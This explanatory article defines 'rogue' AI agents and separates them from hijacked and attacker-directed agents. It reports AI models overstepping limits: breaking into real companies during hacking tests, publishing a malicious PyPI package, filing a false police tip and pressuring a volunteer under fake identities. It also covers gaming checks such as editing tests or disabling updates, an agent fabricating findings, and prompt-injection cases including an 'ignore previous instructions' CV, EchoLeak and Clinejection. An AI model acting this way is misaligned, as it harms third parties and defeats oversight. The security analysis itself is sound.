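# Rogue AI agents: approved systems that act outside their authority, and how they differ from outside attackers

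## AI agents, their access, and the attacker that security was built to stop

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Organisations give agents accounts and passwords and use them for email, purchasing, customer support and programming. Occasionally, an agent that its own organisation approved does something nobody asked for, with no outsider controlling it. Engineers, journalists and officials now call such agents "rogue".

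The Indian Express wrote in August 2026 that, until recently, computer security largely meant defending systems against human adversaries, such as criminals after bank details, ransomware gangs and hackers working for a state. AI was a tool these people might use for their own purposes. Many of the controls in a company's network are still designed to stop a human attacker who is trying to get in from outside.

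### How an agent works

An agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot gives an answer and stops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, combines the user's request and standing instructions into one text (the prompt) and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as one that runs a command and reports the output. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. When the text grows too long for the model to take in at once, Codex replaces it with a condensed version and continues.

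Suppose a developer types that the test for invoice totals is failing and asks the agent to fix it. (A test is a small program that checks whether other code gives the right answer.) The harness places that sentence in the prompt after its instructions, a list of the available tools and the current folder. The model first outputs a request to run the test. The harness runs it and returns an error, because the test expected 110 and got 100. The model then requests the file that computes totals, and the harness adds it to the prompt. The model's next output is a diagnosis that someone deleted the line that adds tax, along with a request to put the line back. The harness makes the edit and, at the model's next request, runs the test again, which passes. The model writes a closing message, which the developer receives along with the changed file.

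The developer chose the goal but didn't specify how to reach it. Instead of restoring the tax line, the model could have made the test pass by requesting an edit that changed the test's expected value to 100. In another case, the test might fail because it needs a database that the agent cannot reach, and the agent might find a colleague's password for it while searching the project. Using that password would be one more tool call, which the harness would handle like any other. In Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*, Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, argues that much of what people call an agent's autonomy is the agent deciding what its users left unspecified.

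The number of blanks depends on the system. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) places AI systems on a scale from level 0, which gives one fixed response to one request, to level 4, which plans, acts and learns continuously. The coding agent would fall at about level 3, for systems that plan, act and reflect with little oversight. The survey rates that level as high risk and says behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit as autonomy rises.

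Some of the limits on an agent are only text. Codex inserts a message into the prompt ahead of the user's request that lists the folders the agent may write to, describes its network access and gives the conditions under which it should ask the user before running a command. These limits hold only as far as the model follows them. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it, and a sound one blocks writes to a forbidden folder whatever the prompt contains. Codex has a sandbox, but it covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Bolin notes that tools the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Some security researchers want to rely on this kind of enforcement throughout. The Indian Express cites a paper by Mihai Christodorescu of Google and colleagues, who call agent security a "systems problem" and say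 developers should build the surrounding software on the assumption that the model will make mistakes or that someone will manipulate it.

### How an agent gets its access

An agent that works on a company's systems needs an identity, a credential and permissions, just as a new employee does. The identity is an entry in the system's list of users. The credential is a password, key or token that proves the identity. The permissions are whatever the technical controls allow that identity to do.

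In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose vocabulary the field still uses, Saltzer and Schroeder picture each protected object behind a wall with a guarded door. The guard authenticates people by demanding something that only the right person should have, such as a password. Authorisation determines what that person may do. In their airline example, a reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while the staff who board a flight may also print its full passenger list. If the clerk asks for that list, the guard refuses because he lacks authorisation, even though his identity has been authenticated.

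Agents get their access in several ways. A coding agent on a laptop usually starts with the developer's own files and logins, except those a sandbox blocks. An office assistant more often uses a delegated token. The user clicks "allow", and the calendar service issues a key that lets the assistant act in that user's name. OAuth is the standard behind many such buttons. It is also the primary method of authorising agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common connector between AI models and outside software, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Agents that run unattended may have their own accounts or share one account as a group.

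Much can go wrong in this arrangement before any agent misbehaves. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber-security agency, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The paper describes a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. It also warns that outsiders can steal keys that organisations never change, share among several agents or protect badly. Shared keys cause problems even if nobody steals them. If ten agents use one key, the log shows one identity, so nobody can tell from the log alone which agent deleted a file.

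Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agents from people and to link each agent's actions to the person who delegated the work. They mostly ask the public how this should be done. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal responses. Galluzzo is due to present NIST's next steps on 10 November 2026.

### The attack that defenders expect

In an external attack, someone outside the organisation tries to gain or misuse access to its systems. Models of these attacks divide the process into different numbers of steps, but they usually include four: getting in, gaining more privileges, moving to other systems, and stealing or damaging something.

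An outside attacker starts with no access and needs a stolen password, an email that tricks an employee into opening a malicious file, or a flaw in a server that faces the internet. Defenders watch for logins from an unfamiliar country or device, long runs of failed password attempts, and traffic that matches known attack code.

The first account an attacker gets into rarely has much access, so the attacker looks for more privileges, perhaps through a flaw in the operating system or an administrator's password that someone left in a file. The signs are an ordinary account joining the administrators' group, a program gaining higher rights than it started with, and attempts to read a machine's stored passwords.

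The attacker uses those privileges to move to other machines, which security people call lateral movement. An accountant's laptop that starts scanning the network is suspicious, and so is an account that logs in to forty computers within an hour.

The attacker then steals data or causes damage. Defenders look for large transfers to unknown addresses, big compressed archives in odd places, mass deletion or encryption of files, and backups that stop running. An alarm at this step is late, so defenders put much of their detection effort into catching the attack earlier.

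An attacker can follow the same sequence through an approved agent. Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a hypothetical case in which a company connects a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts customer-support tickets, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker then compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on old authorisation decisions, the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check for each request. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, and gains customer data and the ability to manipulate payments. This is still an external attack, and a defender watching for lateral movement might catch it.

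At every step, defenders look for departures from normal behaviour, such as an account in the wrong place, at the wrong time or with the wrong rights. This approach has a known weakness even against outsiders. Detection tools learn what normal behaviour looks like, and according to the guidance, an intruder who acts under a trusted agent's identity may go unnoticed until an anomaly is confirmed, and the audit log looks legitimate until then.

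### Least privilege, and what it leaves open

One old remedy is least privilege, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder, which requires every program and user to work with only the privileges the job needs. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege. Both reasons apply whether the problem comes from an insider or an outsider. The Australian Signals Directorate calls strict adherence to the principle critical for agents.

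Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program, which does the same few things every month that an administrator can list in advance. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. The coding agent has to read the project and run the tests. It may also have to download a newer version of a library or look inside the database, but nobody knows which until the agent has looked at the error. If an administrator grants too little access, the agent keeps stopping to ask, so the administrator is tempted to grant more. A company does this in another of the Directorate's scenarios. To reduce friction, it gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and it evaluates those permissions only once, when it first deploys the agent.

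Even permissions that exactly match an agent's task can be misused. A coding agent needs permission to edit tests because sometimes the test is wrong, but the same permission lets it change a correct test so that faulty code passes. The account, the file and the operation are the same in both cases, so an ordinary permission setting cannot allow one and forbid the other. To tell them apart, someone has to read the edit and know why it was made.

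In a plainer example from the Directorate's guidance, an organisation gives an agent the goal of maximising a system's uptime, and the agent disables security updates because they require reboots. Nobody who runs the system wanted it left unpatched. If the agent has a valid key and permission to manage the update settings, authentication succeeds because the request does come from the agent, and authorisation succeeds because the agent is allowed to change those settings. None of the four steps of an attack has taken place, so there is no strange login, new administrator or outgoing data to notice, and the log shows a routine change by a trusted account.

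Both checks worked as designed. They compared the request with the agent's permissions, but not with its authority, which is what the people in charge had agreed to let it do. In this case the authority was narrower than the permissions, and perhaps no one had written it down. Saltzer and Schroeder had already used "unauthorized" to cover whatever happens contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information. They also noted that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user, and called this the biggest complication in a general-purpose system that people use remotely.

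In a small case of this sort made public in August 2026, an AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted, according to ABC News. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about the incident and classed it as specification gaming, its term for a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. The Directorate does not specify whether the booking system accepted the changes as ordinary requests or the assistant exploited a flaw, so the case is less clear-cut than that of the uptime agent. But the notice mentions no attacker behind the assistant.

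## What makes an approved agent rogue

Whether the gym's booking assistant was rogue depends on the definition used. People disagree about whether an agent is still rogue when an outside attacker was involved, and about how much harm there has to be.

### Definitions in use

OWASP, a non-profit, publishes lists of the most serious security risks in software. In December 2025 it released a top ten for AI agents, with "Rogue Agents" (ASI10) as the last entry. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the list's announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, describes the entry as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Misalignment means that an AI system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or deployers intended. The announcement's example is a coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a production database.

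That description doesn't involve an attacker. But *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, applies the term to any agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised" and acts independently. It lists the causes as gradual drift in the agent's behaviour, compromised components, and repeated injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text the agent will read. OWASP also has a separate entry, Agent Goal Hijack, for agents that someone steers towards other objectives, so a single incident can fall under both entries. *OWASP ASI10*, a glossary page from the security vendor PointGuard AI, offers a way to reconcile them: a hijack may start the problem, while ASI10 concerns how the agent behaves afterwards.

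This breadth suits an engineer who has to stop an agent from deleting files and can look for the cause afterwards. It is less useful to an organisation that needs to know whether it has an intruder.

In 2024, the security company Trend Micro divided rogue AI systems into three kinds by cause. An accidental rogue does harm through error, with no attacker involved. A subverted rogue is one that an attacker has turned to their own ends, and a malicious rogue is one that an attacker deployed to do harm.

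Researchers who study catastrophic risk use "rogue" for something much larger. Yoshua Bengio's 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* is about autonomous systems that could do catastrophic harm to a large part of humanity. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, uses "rogue AIs" for the danger that people lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves. The gym assistant poses neither danger. Bengio's sense also includes a system that a malicious person builds to cause destruction, which may be doing exactly what its owner wants.

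### A working definition

A narrower definition is more useful to an organisation that wants to tell its own agents' misconduct from an attack. Under this definition, an approved agent is rogue when it acts outside its authority and neither an outsider nor a principal directed the action. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts.

An agent is approved if the organisation knowingly deployed it and gave it access to do a task. A tool that an employee connects to the company's email without telling anyone is a different problem, because the company doesn't know what is running on its systems. Agents in tests count as approved, because tests can involve real credentials and, as several companies found in 2026, a real network.

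Authority is harder to determine, because principals rarely write down everything they have agreed to. A manager who asks a clerk to find a meeting room does not add that the clerk may not cancel a colleague's booking to get one, because both take that for granted. Similarly, the gym user had never discussed whether the assistant could remove another customer from a waiting list. When the instructions don't cover an action, whether it was authorized depends on what the principals took for granted when they set the task, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

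After any mishap, a company has an interest in saying that its agent had no authority to do what it did. Evidence from before the act, such as the agent's instructions, the task description and what the company had previously tolerated, should therefore count for more than a statement made afterwards.

A person directs an act by choosing it and steering the agent to it. An administrator who carelessly grants an agent too much access helps cause a deletion but does not direct it. Under this definition, an agent can be rogue even when people bear much of the blame for what it did.

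The word "rogue" can also describe individual acts, although OWASP's heading applies it to the agent, as though the agent itself had changed. An agent might handle a thousand support tickets correctly and then issue an unapproved refund on the next one. The refund would be rogue behaviour, but the agent's other work would still be sound.

### Permission, authority and intention

An agent can have permission to do something without the authority to do it, or the authority without the permission. The table gives some simple cases, several of them from the discussion of access above. The email case is adapted from an example by Sotiropoulos.

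| Case | Do the controls allow it? | Is it within the agent's authority? | Who directed it? | Rogue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent restores a deleted line that adds tax | Yes | Yes | The developer | No |
| A coding agent changes a correct test so that faulty code passes | Yes | No | Nobody | Yes |
| A purchasing agent tries to place an order its manager wants, but its account lacks the right | No | Yes | The manager | No, the order simply fails |
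| An agent tries to write to a forbidden folder and the sandbox blocks it | No | No | Nobody | Yes, as an attempt |
| An email assistant sends old attachments to a stranger because a message contains hidden instructions | Yes | No | An outsider | No, it is a hijacked agent |
| A manager has an agent copy a colleague's private mail, against company rules | Yes | No | The manager | No, the manager is misusing it |

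None of the columns records what the agent was trying to achieve, so an agent that oversteps for a good reason gets the same label as one that does so for a bad reason. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on an example from research published in July by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In a simulation, Claude overrode the decision of a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, and it may have acted ethically in doing so. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, still called it a clear example of AI out of control "even if the motivations were ethical", and asked who could be sure that an AI system would always act on ethical motives later.

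Under the working definition, Claude's act in the simulation was rogue because the decision belonged to a human. A good motive would not give the agent authority it lacked, even if it made people glad of the result. Motive is also very hard to establish, which is a practical reason to leave it out of the definition. Anthropic made a claim about what its models believed and had to withdraw it within six weeks, as the test incidents below show.

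### Why surprise is a poor test

An agent can be rogue without doing anything unexpected, and unexpected behavior alone doesn't make it rogue. Such behavior is still a good reason to look more closely, and Sotiropoulos includes unexpected use of tools among the things a rogue agent may do.

Suppose a company knows from testing that its filing agent deletes the wrong folder about once in 1,000 runs. If the agent runs 10,000 times a day, the company should expect about ten wrong deletions daily. By running the agent anyway, the company accepts that risk, but it does not authorise the agent to delete those folders. The company's knowledge of the error rate may well affect how much blame it bears.

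In September 2026 Anthropic reported on a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated limits. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. Anyone who has seen these figures should expect further runs to go wrong fairly often, but going outside the limits is still unauthorised even when it is expected.

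An agent may find a good solution that nobody had thought of. Suppose a developer asks it to speed up a report that takes four hours every night. The agent discovers that the program calculates everything twice, removes the duplicate step and gets the same figures in two hours. The developer is astonished, but the agent is not rogue, because it edited only the program it was told to edit.

### Real companies in a simulated exercise

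The definition is harder to apply to a group of hacking tests in which AI models broke into real companies. Anthropic first described these incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total.

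Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information called the flag. Anthropic told each model in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic was using. The prompt did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

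In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It did this in four runs, taking credentials and gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company's systems were real, and it continued the attack.

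An internal research model could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding, from a cloud account it had entered, that the company was real.

Claude Mythos 5 went to much greater lengths. Inside the exercise, it found a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and wait for the fictional company to install it. Publishing required a PyPI account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. Claude tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider that worked. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but fifteen real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security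 company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had been given false information about where they were, and that models in a hacking exercise are deliberately instructed to attack. It thought Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. Some of the trade press kept this interpretation even after Anthropic revised its account. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* said the environment had accidentally given the model false information.

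Anthropic's September assessment was harsher. By then the company had found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic now said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It found that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever reading of the evidence justified carrying on, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

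Several experiments led to this change. In one, researchers took the tool outputs Mythos 5 had received during the PyPI run and showed them, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. So Mythos 5 could recognize the signs, but something in the long run of earlier work pushed it towards concluding that the system wasn't real.

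The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to the malicious package, editing the preceding output to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

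In another experiment, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it. Clear limits on its authority would probably have helped a good deal, but the model could still exceed them by continuing what it was already doing.

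These results have limits. The replays start partway through a run, so the model may just be continuing harmful behaviour from earlier in that run, and Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders to classify the responses. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, though it has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate investigation.

People drew the boundary wrongly. They left the network open, and none of the four prompts stated any limits or specified which systems were in scope, so the agents had no instruction about scope to disobey. When Opus 4.7 first contacted the real company, it was following a reasonable instruction in an environment that had been badly described to it.

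Anthropic and Irregular had agreed to an attack on a fictional company, not a real one, and could not have consented on a real company's behalf. No outsider steered the models towards the real targets, and no principal chose them. The break-ins therefore count as rogue behaviour, including those in which the agent broke no explicit instruction.

An act can fall outside an agent's authority under this definition even if the agent was misinformed, but how serious the act is still depends on the information the agent had. The first contact with a real system looks much like an honest mistake. It is harder to call Opus 4.7's actions a mistake once it had identified the company as real in its reasoning, or Mythos 5's when it was looking for money to pay for a phone number. Even in July, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the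 model believed about its surroundings.

Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company. The same reasoning applies here, because internet access did not authorise the model to break into another company's systems. How serious the model's lapse was depends on its instructions and on whether it had any sign that the company was real, but the account is too brief to establish either.

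### A false tip without a break-in

An agent can also do harm through a public web form. On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through the Philadelphia Police Department's website. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It wrote in the first person that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page. The page did not describe any suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

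The police system flagged the message as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the message on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable and objected to an AI system presenting fabricated information as if it came from someone who knew something about a killing.

No technical control stopped Claude, and the department found no sign of unauthorised access to its systems. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thought Claude seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

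Anthropic evidently considers the fabricated murder tip to have been outside the model's authority, since its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have" as a category of incident. That judgement was made after the event, and the instructions only partly support it. One could argue that they already forbade the tip because it was destructive. The better argument is that nobody who sets up a web-browsing exercise thinks it includes giving false information to the police. The tip was rogue behaviour on that ground, but the principals had left a great deal unsaid.

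In a different evaluation in the same report, Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted several times anyway, because it mistakenly expected another confirmation page. The model broke an explicit instruction, but this looks like a slip that any hurried person might make. The murder tip is more troubling, even though it broke no explicit rule about forms. How clearly an agent breaks its instructions is evidently a poor guide to how worrying its behaviour is.

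### Human decisions and the agents' choices

Some researchers prefer not to use the word "rogue". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it to Scientific American in August, after the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models had acted outside the intended scope of its hacking tests. The AI Security Institute counted 19 such actions across 122 runs with seven models, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had deliberately switched on internet access, the developers' cyber safety filters were off, and some prompts contained mistakes. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 created fake identities and pressed a volunteer who maintained a real software project to approve malicious code. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

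"You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell said. She sees this as an old problem in machine learning called reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In the magazine's paraphrase, she thinks talk of an AI "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions that made the incident possible. In this incident, people chose the hacking task and removed the filters, and no one was watching closely. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that the common failure in that summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, had raised the same concern in Fortune (2026) about Anthropic's tests.

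Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their operators. Interviewed for the same article, he pointed instead to agents repeatedly taking unauthorised routes when those routes looked useful. Similar behaviour at several developers suggested to him that the problem was hard to fix, since the companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to eliminate it and have not managed to. He also said that the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

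The institute's results give him some support, because in some runs the agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. An order to hack explains why an agent attacks something, but not why it should turn to a real volunteer when a permitted route is available. His inference from cases at several developers is weaker, because many of them share the same unusual conditions of a hacking task with safeguards off. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

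The October report, published two months after these interviews, includes cases in which hacking was not the task. In one, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool. According to Search Engine Journal, the model found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there and finish its calculations. In another evaluation, Mythos 5 took access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every browser, and used them to query the map's server directly for data otherwise available only for a fee. The server accepted the tokens, so the model technically had permission, but nobody had agreed to that use of them.

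Mitchell's explanation does not fit these cases well, because the models had been asked for calculations and property data. Her worry about the word "rogue" is still fair, since it can make an incident sound as if it began with the machine. Any account of the break-ins has to include the people who left the network open and, as Hobbhahn argues, what the models did once they were through. It is much less certain how often agents behave like this in ordinary work. Anthropic says the October cases had minimal real-world impact, but it was reporting on its own models.

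## Rogue agents, hijacked agents and attackers who use agents

In the test incidents at Anthropic, no outsider chose the real targets. In other incidents, an AI agent does similar damage because someone outside the organisation wants it to. The agent may belong to the attacker, or it may be the victim's own agent, which the attacker has redirected. All of these incidents can look alike at first, because the victim sees an account reading files it has no reason to read.

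### Whose goal and whose access

Two questions separate most of these cases: whose goal does the action serve, and whose access does it use?

| Case | Whose goal? | Whose access? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human hacker logs in with a stolen password | The hacker's | An employee's | External attack |
| An outsider sends their own agent to break in | The outsider's | None at first, then whatever the agent can steal | External attack |
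| An outsider steers the victim's agent | The outsider's | The agent's, which the victim granted | External attack through a hijacked agent |
| An employee uses an agent for something the company forbids | The employee's | The employee's or the agent's, which the company granted | Misuse by an insider |
| An approved agent acts on its own | No person chose the act | The agent's, which the company granted | Rogue behaviour |

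Investigators can often use logs to answer the question about access, but seldom to identify the goal. Suppose an AI support agent's account queries a customer database for a celebrity's home address. The database would record the same query whether an outsider hid the request in a support ticket, a curious employee asked for the address, or the agent looked it up unprompted while working on an unrelated complaint.

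An agent that acts on its own is usually still working on the task its principal set, as the uptime agent was. The last row therefore depends on whether a person chose the act, not on whether the agent had acquired its own goal.

Official and academic classifications make similar distinctions. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates attacks on a model, through hostile text or corrupted training data, from the risk that an "uncompromised" model does harm anyway. It also asks respondents to leave out the use of agents for cyberattacks, which is the second row of the table. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a working paper by an independent researcher, counts deployed agents and an organisation's own users as internal threats, and hostile documents and other people's agents as external threats,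 even when they do their damage through one of the organisation's own agents.

### The confused deputy

The problem in the third row is older than AI agents. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without access induces it to use its own legitimate access for them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

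Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file where it should write debugging information. The compiler also kept a file in its own directory with statistics on how people used the programming language. To allow this, Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

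One customer gave the billing file's name as the place to write the debugging information. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to that file. It was, so the debugging information replaced the billing records. The customer had no permission to change the file but had not broken into anything.

The trouble, in Hardy's analysis, was that the compiler's access came from two sources. Some came from the customer who ran it and some from Tymshare, and the compiler had no way to tell the operating system which it meant to use. (Hardy calls this access "authority", but in the terms used above it is permission, since the operating system enforced it.)

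The obvious repairs did not work well. The compiler could not block all writes to other directories, because customers had good reasons to request them. It could block writes to the billing file, but the same directory held other sensitive files. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two sources of access, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a name. Customers had no capability for the billing file, so they could not give one to the compiler, and the compiler could not use Tymshare's access by mistake.

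### Prompt injection

An AI agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The company that deployed it gave it access, and it reads text from people who don't have that access. In a prompt injection, text from an untrusted source gets into the model's prompt and the model treats it as an instruction. The injection is indirect if the attacker never uses the AI system but writes something the system later reads.

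In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system asks a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has made a decision that belonged to the recruiter.

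The comparison in the title is with an attack on databases. A website might build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a search box, so a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never executes the text.

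A language model has no such separation. It receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to give priority to the recruiter, which makes an attack harder but still possible. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix in current designs, though he says research into defences is active.

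His advice is to limit what a confused model can do. He likes a rule from an online exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's, so an agent reading a stranger's email would have only the stranger's access. The rule is close in spirit to Hardy's capabilities, but it offers little protection against rogue behaviour, because an agent that reads only its principal's files keeps all its privileges and can still exceed its authority.

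The best-documented example in an office product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails, spreadsheets and chats. The security company Aim Security found it in 2025. One specially written email could cause Copilot to send internal data to an outsider without the recipient clicking on anything (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*). The sender had no access to the company's files, but Copilot did because it was working for an employee who had access. Copilot's built-in protections were supposed to let users reach only their own files (Fortune, 2025), but such a rule does not stop an outsider who gets the user's own assistant to fetch them.

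As far as anyone has reported, EchoLeak was only a demonstration by researchers. Microsoft told Fortune that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, also lists no exploitation as of June 2025.

Criminals or pranksters have since used the same method in a real attack. The developers of Cline, a popular AI coding tool, used an AI agent to sort problem reports, which anyone could post on the project's public page. In February 2026 someone put instructions for the agent in the title of a report. The agent followed them, and the attacker ended up with the key for publishing new versions of Cline, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). An altered version stayed online for about eight hours, and people downloaded it about 4,000 times. The altered version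 installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, with full access to the user's computer.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the security researcher Adnan Khan had published the flaw eight days before the attack. The attacker is unknown. In a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Khan has said that he tested the flaw only on a copy of the project.

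Cline's sorting agent was hijacked, because it was approved and an outsider steered it. The copies of OpenClaw were unapproved software on the computers where they were installed. Neither was rogue, although a developer who found an unfamiliar AI agent with full control of a laptop might well have called it that.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In the second row of the table, an outside attacker brings the agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case detected by the company in mid-September 2025, in which a group it calls GTG-1002 used the coding agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

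The group built software that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. One copy might scan a server while another checked whether a stolen password worked. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times performing several operations a second. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours examining a target, finding a weakness and preparing an attack. A human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings before approving the break-in. Later, Claude worked inside a database for two to six hours, and a person took five to twenty minutes to approve the data to copy out.

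Anthropic calls this the first documented cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention at scale. That description is more accurate for the hours of work than for the decisions, because people entered the targets, approved the move from looking around to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to keep. This was therefore an external attack directed by people, even though each decision took them only a few minutes.

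Claude was working for the operators who lied to it. They opened the accounts, set the tasks and received the results. In a hijacking, by contrast, an attacker takes control of an agent from the people it works for. Anthropic had not agreed to this use of its model and banned the accounts, so the campaign was a misuse of its product, but people still chose what Claude did.

Claude often overstated its findings to the spies and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work or by presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported. They had not asked it to fabricate anything, so an attacker's agent can fail its operator much as a company's agent can. These failures did not change who was attacking the targeted organisations.

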